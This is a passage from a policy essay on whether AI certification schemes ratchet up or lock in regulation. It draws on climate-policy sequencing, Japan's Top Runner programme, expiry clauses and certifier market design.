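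For AI, this favours settling audits, liability and state powers in a single bill rather than in a series of small ones. That may be partly why federal proposals keep combining new duties with preemption. However, Martinelli and Tommasi's result depends on vetoes, and no AI company has a formal veto.

### Lessons from climate policy

Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman applied the idea of building support step by step to climate change in *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015). They argue that helping green industries builds support for regulating carbon. According to the summary of their advice in *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), governments should start with policies that give concentrated benefits to a few well-organised renewable energy companies and investors. Those companies will then back tougher measures, such as a price on carbon.

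Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues developed this into a more general theory of sequencing in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), and published it the next year as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*. They ask what prevents a stricter policy now and which early step would weaken that obstacle. The table lists their four kinds of obstacle, with possible equivalents for AI.

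| Obstacle | Step that seems to have weakened it | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Germany paid around €500 per megawatt-hour for solar power in 2000 to create a market in which it could become cheaper | Early certificates pay for better and cheaper tests |
| Opposition from those who would lose | German subsidies went to new companies outside the large utilities, which had resisted renewable energy | Certifiers and insurers come to want more testing |
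| Weak institutions | California's air quality agency built up expert staff for decades before it took on climate change | A state department learns from the certifiers' data |
| Fear that other places won't act | Other states copied California's car standards, and federal standards repeatedly followed | States recognise each other's certificates |

Germany and California both tightened their policies. In the early 2000s, each aimed to get 20% of its electricity from renewable sources by 2020. By the end of the decade, the targets were 30% for Germany and 33% for California. Germany later added a goal of at least 80% by 2050, and California added one of 50% by 2030.

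Pahle and colleagues admit that it is very hard in practice to show that sequencing worked. One has to establish that an obstacle existed, that the early policy helped to remove it, and that the stricter policy followed as a result. They also chose two of the world's most ambitious governments, which might have tightened their policies anyway.

A later study of many more countries, *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022), found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing across the G20 and 18 other large emitters. This makes it hard to claim that weaker climate policies usually rule out a carbon price. But governments would probably adopt easy policies before hard ones even if the easy ones didn't make the hard ones more likely, so the pattern doesn't show that the first steps caused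 the later ones.

### Why the same step can create allies or opponents

Meckling's team recommends giving concentrated benefits to a few well-organised companies, which is what critics of narrow certification fear. Whether those companies help or obstruct the next policy depends largely on whether it adds to or replaces those benefits.

Suppose a solar company earns $10 million a year with a subsidy. A carbon price would make coal power more expensive, so the company would earn $14 million if the subsidy continued. If the carbon price replaced the subsidy, the company would earn only $7 million. It would therefore support a carbon price added to the subsidy but oppose one that replaced it. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence of such opposition in Germany, where renewable energy companies have been a significant force against a stricter carbon price that would replace their support.

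An AI company that sells testing software resembles the solar company in the first case, because a stricter law would bring it more customers. A developer whose certificate protects it from lawsuits resembles the solar company in the second case if a stricter law would end that protection. One scheme can create both kinds of company, so its effect on later reform depends on which kind has more influence.

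### What makes lock-in more likely

No one has measured how much each of the following conditions matters, but the theories and cases agree fairly well on their direction.

A large reward for certification makes lock-in more likely because companies have more reason to lobby to keep it. Immunity from lawsuits could justify an expensive lobbying campaign, but Connecticut's evidence rule probably wouldn't.

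Lock-in is more likely when stronger rules would end the reward for certification than when they would preserve an equally large one. Lawmakers can try to win over certified developers by promising to keep part of the reward, but developers may not believe them because a later legislature can break the promise.

The number of firms that gain matters because, as Olson argued, small groups organise more easily than large ones. The firms also have to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on Illinois's SB 3444, although both stood to get the same protection. Lock-in would be more likely if the largest developers settled on a common position, and a shared standards body could help them do so.

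Favoured firms are easier to beat when organised groups would profit from a stronger rule. In 2010, utilities and renewable energy companies helped defend California's climate law against a ballot measure that would have effectively repealed it. The Consumer Attorneys of California similarly opposed SB 813's liability shield. Rival developers are less reliable allies for reformers, because a company that can't get a certificate may prefer no rules at all.

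Public attention after an accident can overcome a well-organised lobby. In Callander's account, politicians can safely ignore voters who won't change their vote over an issue, and a serious accident makes more voters willing to change it. But their attention may last only a few months, and a technical rule can take much longer to write, so reformers are better placed if they have a draft ready before the accident. A certification scheme could help by providing tests that a law can adopt at once.

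Finally, lock-in is more likely when the regulator can't judge models for itself and has to rely on the certifiers' judgment. An agency with its own experts can show that a certificate is too weak and propose something better. Germany's environment ministry, founded in 1986 mainly to handle nuclear safety, knew little about energy policy. It learned by running a modest renewable energy law from 1991, and then designed the much stronger law of 2000. Nine years is a long time in AI, and *Radical Optionality*, which argues for building government capacity early, warns that a government that waits for certainty may have too little time to prepare.

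### Expiry dates

Lawmakers can choose the terms of a scheme, even though they can't control accidents or decide which companies will be influential. If they include an expiry date, supporters have to win a vote to keep the scheme, whereas opponents of a permanent scheme have to win a vote to end it. Suppose that any bill to repeal or renew the scheme has a 25% chance of passing because somebody always tries to block it. A permanent scheme then has a 75% chance of surviving an attempt at repeal, while a scheme that expires has only a 25% chance of being renewed.

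A good scheme faces the same risk of lapsing. Even if Connecticut's certificates turn out to prevent injuries, a deadlocked legislature could let the pilot lapse in March 2031.

An expiry date also discourages investment. Connecticut's pilot will run for three and a half years. A certifier that spends $10 million on a testing laboratory and earns $2.5 million a year from it would get back only $8.75 million by the end. It will build the laboratory only if it expects the legislature to renew the scheme or expects work from other states. Otherwise it will stick to cheaper tests, and the state will learn less from the pilot. A longer pilot would help, although certified developers would also have more time to build their businesses around it.

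Pahle and colleagues suggest expiry clauses for subsidies to new technologies, but they also want climate policies that are hard to repeal. A policy can meet both aims if the privileges it grants expire while its requirements stay in force. Similarly, in the European carbon market, governments first gave power companies free permits and later made them buy permits at auction, while the limit on emissions remained. An AI law could end a certificate's legal protection after five years and keep the testing requirement. This wouldn't work for a purely voluntary scheme, because few developers would keep paying for tests after the protection ended.

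### Scheduled tightening and Japan's Top Runner programme

A law can also make the standard rise without another vote. The simplest way is to write the increases into the law, as the European carbon market does by lowering its emissions limit every year. This works when lawmakers know roughly how strict the rule should become, which they don't for AI. A better model for AI may be Japan's Top Runner programme, in which the best product on the market determines the next standard.

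Japan started the Top Runner programme after revising its energy conservation law in 1998. The official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), outlines how it works.

1. Officials and industry measure the energy efficiency of all the products in a category, such as refrigerators.
2. A working group takes the most efficient ordinary product and adds the improvement it expects from new technology.
3. The government makes the result the standard for a target year, usually three to ten years away.
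4. In the target year, each manufacturer's products must meet the standard on average, weighted by the number sold.
5. The government reviews the category and can set a new standard.

For example, if the best refrigerator uses 300 kilowatt-hours a year and the working group expects a 5% improvement, the standard is 285. A manufacturer could meet it if 60% of the refrigerators it sells use 250 and 40% use 330, for an average of 282. The added improvement can be small. According to IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*, the 2010 standard for small air conditioners was only 3% to 4% better than the best models of 2005.

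The results look good. bigEE, a website on energy efficiency in buildings, reports that the average refrigerator's annual energy use fell from 572 kilowatt-hours in 2005 to 326 in 2010, a 43% reduction compared with the 21% forecast. Across 13 kinds of product, the improvement was 48%, compared with a forecast of 35%.

These numbers need some caution because Japan had no comparable market without the programme, so nobody can say how much manufacturers would have improved anyway. Manufacturers may also have beaten the forecasts by so much because the targets were too easy, especially as the industry helps to set them. The guide says every category beat expectations, but its own figures appear to include several that fell short, including one that improved by 13.1% against a forecast of 30.3%. The penalties are also mild. If a manufacturer misses the target, the government first issues a recommendation,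 then publicises it, and only then may order the manufacturer to comply.

For premise 2, Top Runner is attractive because the leading company has less to fear from a stricter standard. It already makes the product that its rivals will have to match, so the next standard costs them more. An AI certificate could work similarly. If one developer reported serious incidents within 24 hours and gave three outside groups full access to its models, other developers would have to do the same within three years to keep their certificates.

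Some parts of the programme wouldn't transfer well. Safety has no agreed unit of measurement like the one for refrigerators' energy use, so developers would argue over which of them was safest. Averaging across models would also be a mistake, because five safe models don't make up for one that helps someone build a weapon. And a developer may hold back if it expects its best result to become the next requirement. For example, it might stop at a 2% rate of dangerous failures when it could reach 1%, because it worries about having to meet the tougher standard in every later model.

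Scheduled tightening has drawbacks for everyone else as well. The Japanese guide acknowledges that more efficient products cost more at first and that the programme substantially burdens manufacturers. In AI, a standard based on the richest developer's practices could exclude smaller developers, however safe their models were. The government would need to check whether each new requirement made models safer or only made certification more expensive.

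### Open entry for certifiers

Connecticut could drop its limit of five certifiers and approve every applicant that met its standard. Approval would then be worth less to the existing certifiers, because newcomers could compete for their clients. Anyone buying an approved certifier would have no reason to pay extra for its approval, unlike the buyers of taxi licences, so the certifiers would lose less if the state later changed the scheme. A larger group would also find it harder to organise a campaign against the change.

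But open entry would make it easier for developers to shop for a lenient certifier. If each certifier wrongly passed a dangerous model 20% of the time, as in the rating-agency example, going from five certifiers to ten would raise a developer's chance of getting at least one undeserved pass from 67% to 89%.

In a small market, open entry can also leave certifiers dependent on very few clients. If ten certifiers shared ten developers equally, each would get all its income from one developer. Open entry is therefore safer when many companies need certificates, or when someone other than the developer chooses the certifier. A state with few developers may do better with a few certifiers whose approval to certify expires at different times, so that newcomers can regularly compete to replace them.

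### Power to widen the scheme without a new law

Japan's Top Runner energy-efficiency programme began with 11 kinds of product and covered 31 by 2015. The law sets general conditions, such as wide use in Japan and high energy consumption, and the government lists the covered products by ordinance. An AI law could similarly let an agency add new harms or more developers once reliable tests existed. Firms that benefited from the original rules would then have to persuade the agency not to expand them, and couldn't stop the change just by blocking a bill.

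The main drawback of a flexible scheme is that developers can't be sure what it will cover in three years. It is also more open to the political interference that Ball wanted to prevent. Clear conditions like Japan's would reduce both problems, though they would also give developers more grounds for challenging a decision in court.

An agency that can widen a scheme can usually narrow it again under a new governor or president. California has dealt with this in climate policy by letting agencies act first and later writing some of their rules into law, so that repealing them would take another vote of the legislature. A legislature could also let the agency widen the scheme but not narrow it. This would protect against weakening, but the agency might then hesitate to add anything because it couldn't correct a mistake by itself. The FRONTIER Act does the reverse for its computing threshold,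 which officials could raise to narrow the scheme but not lower to widen it.
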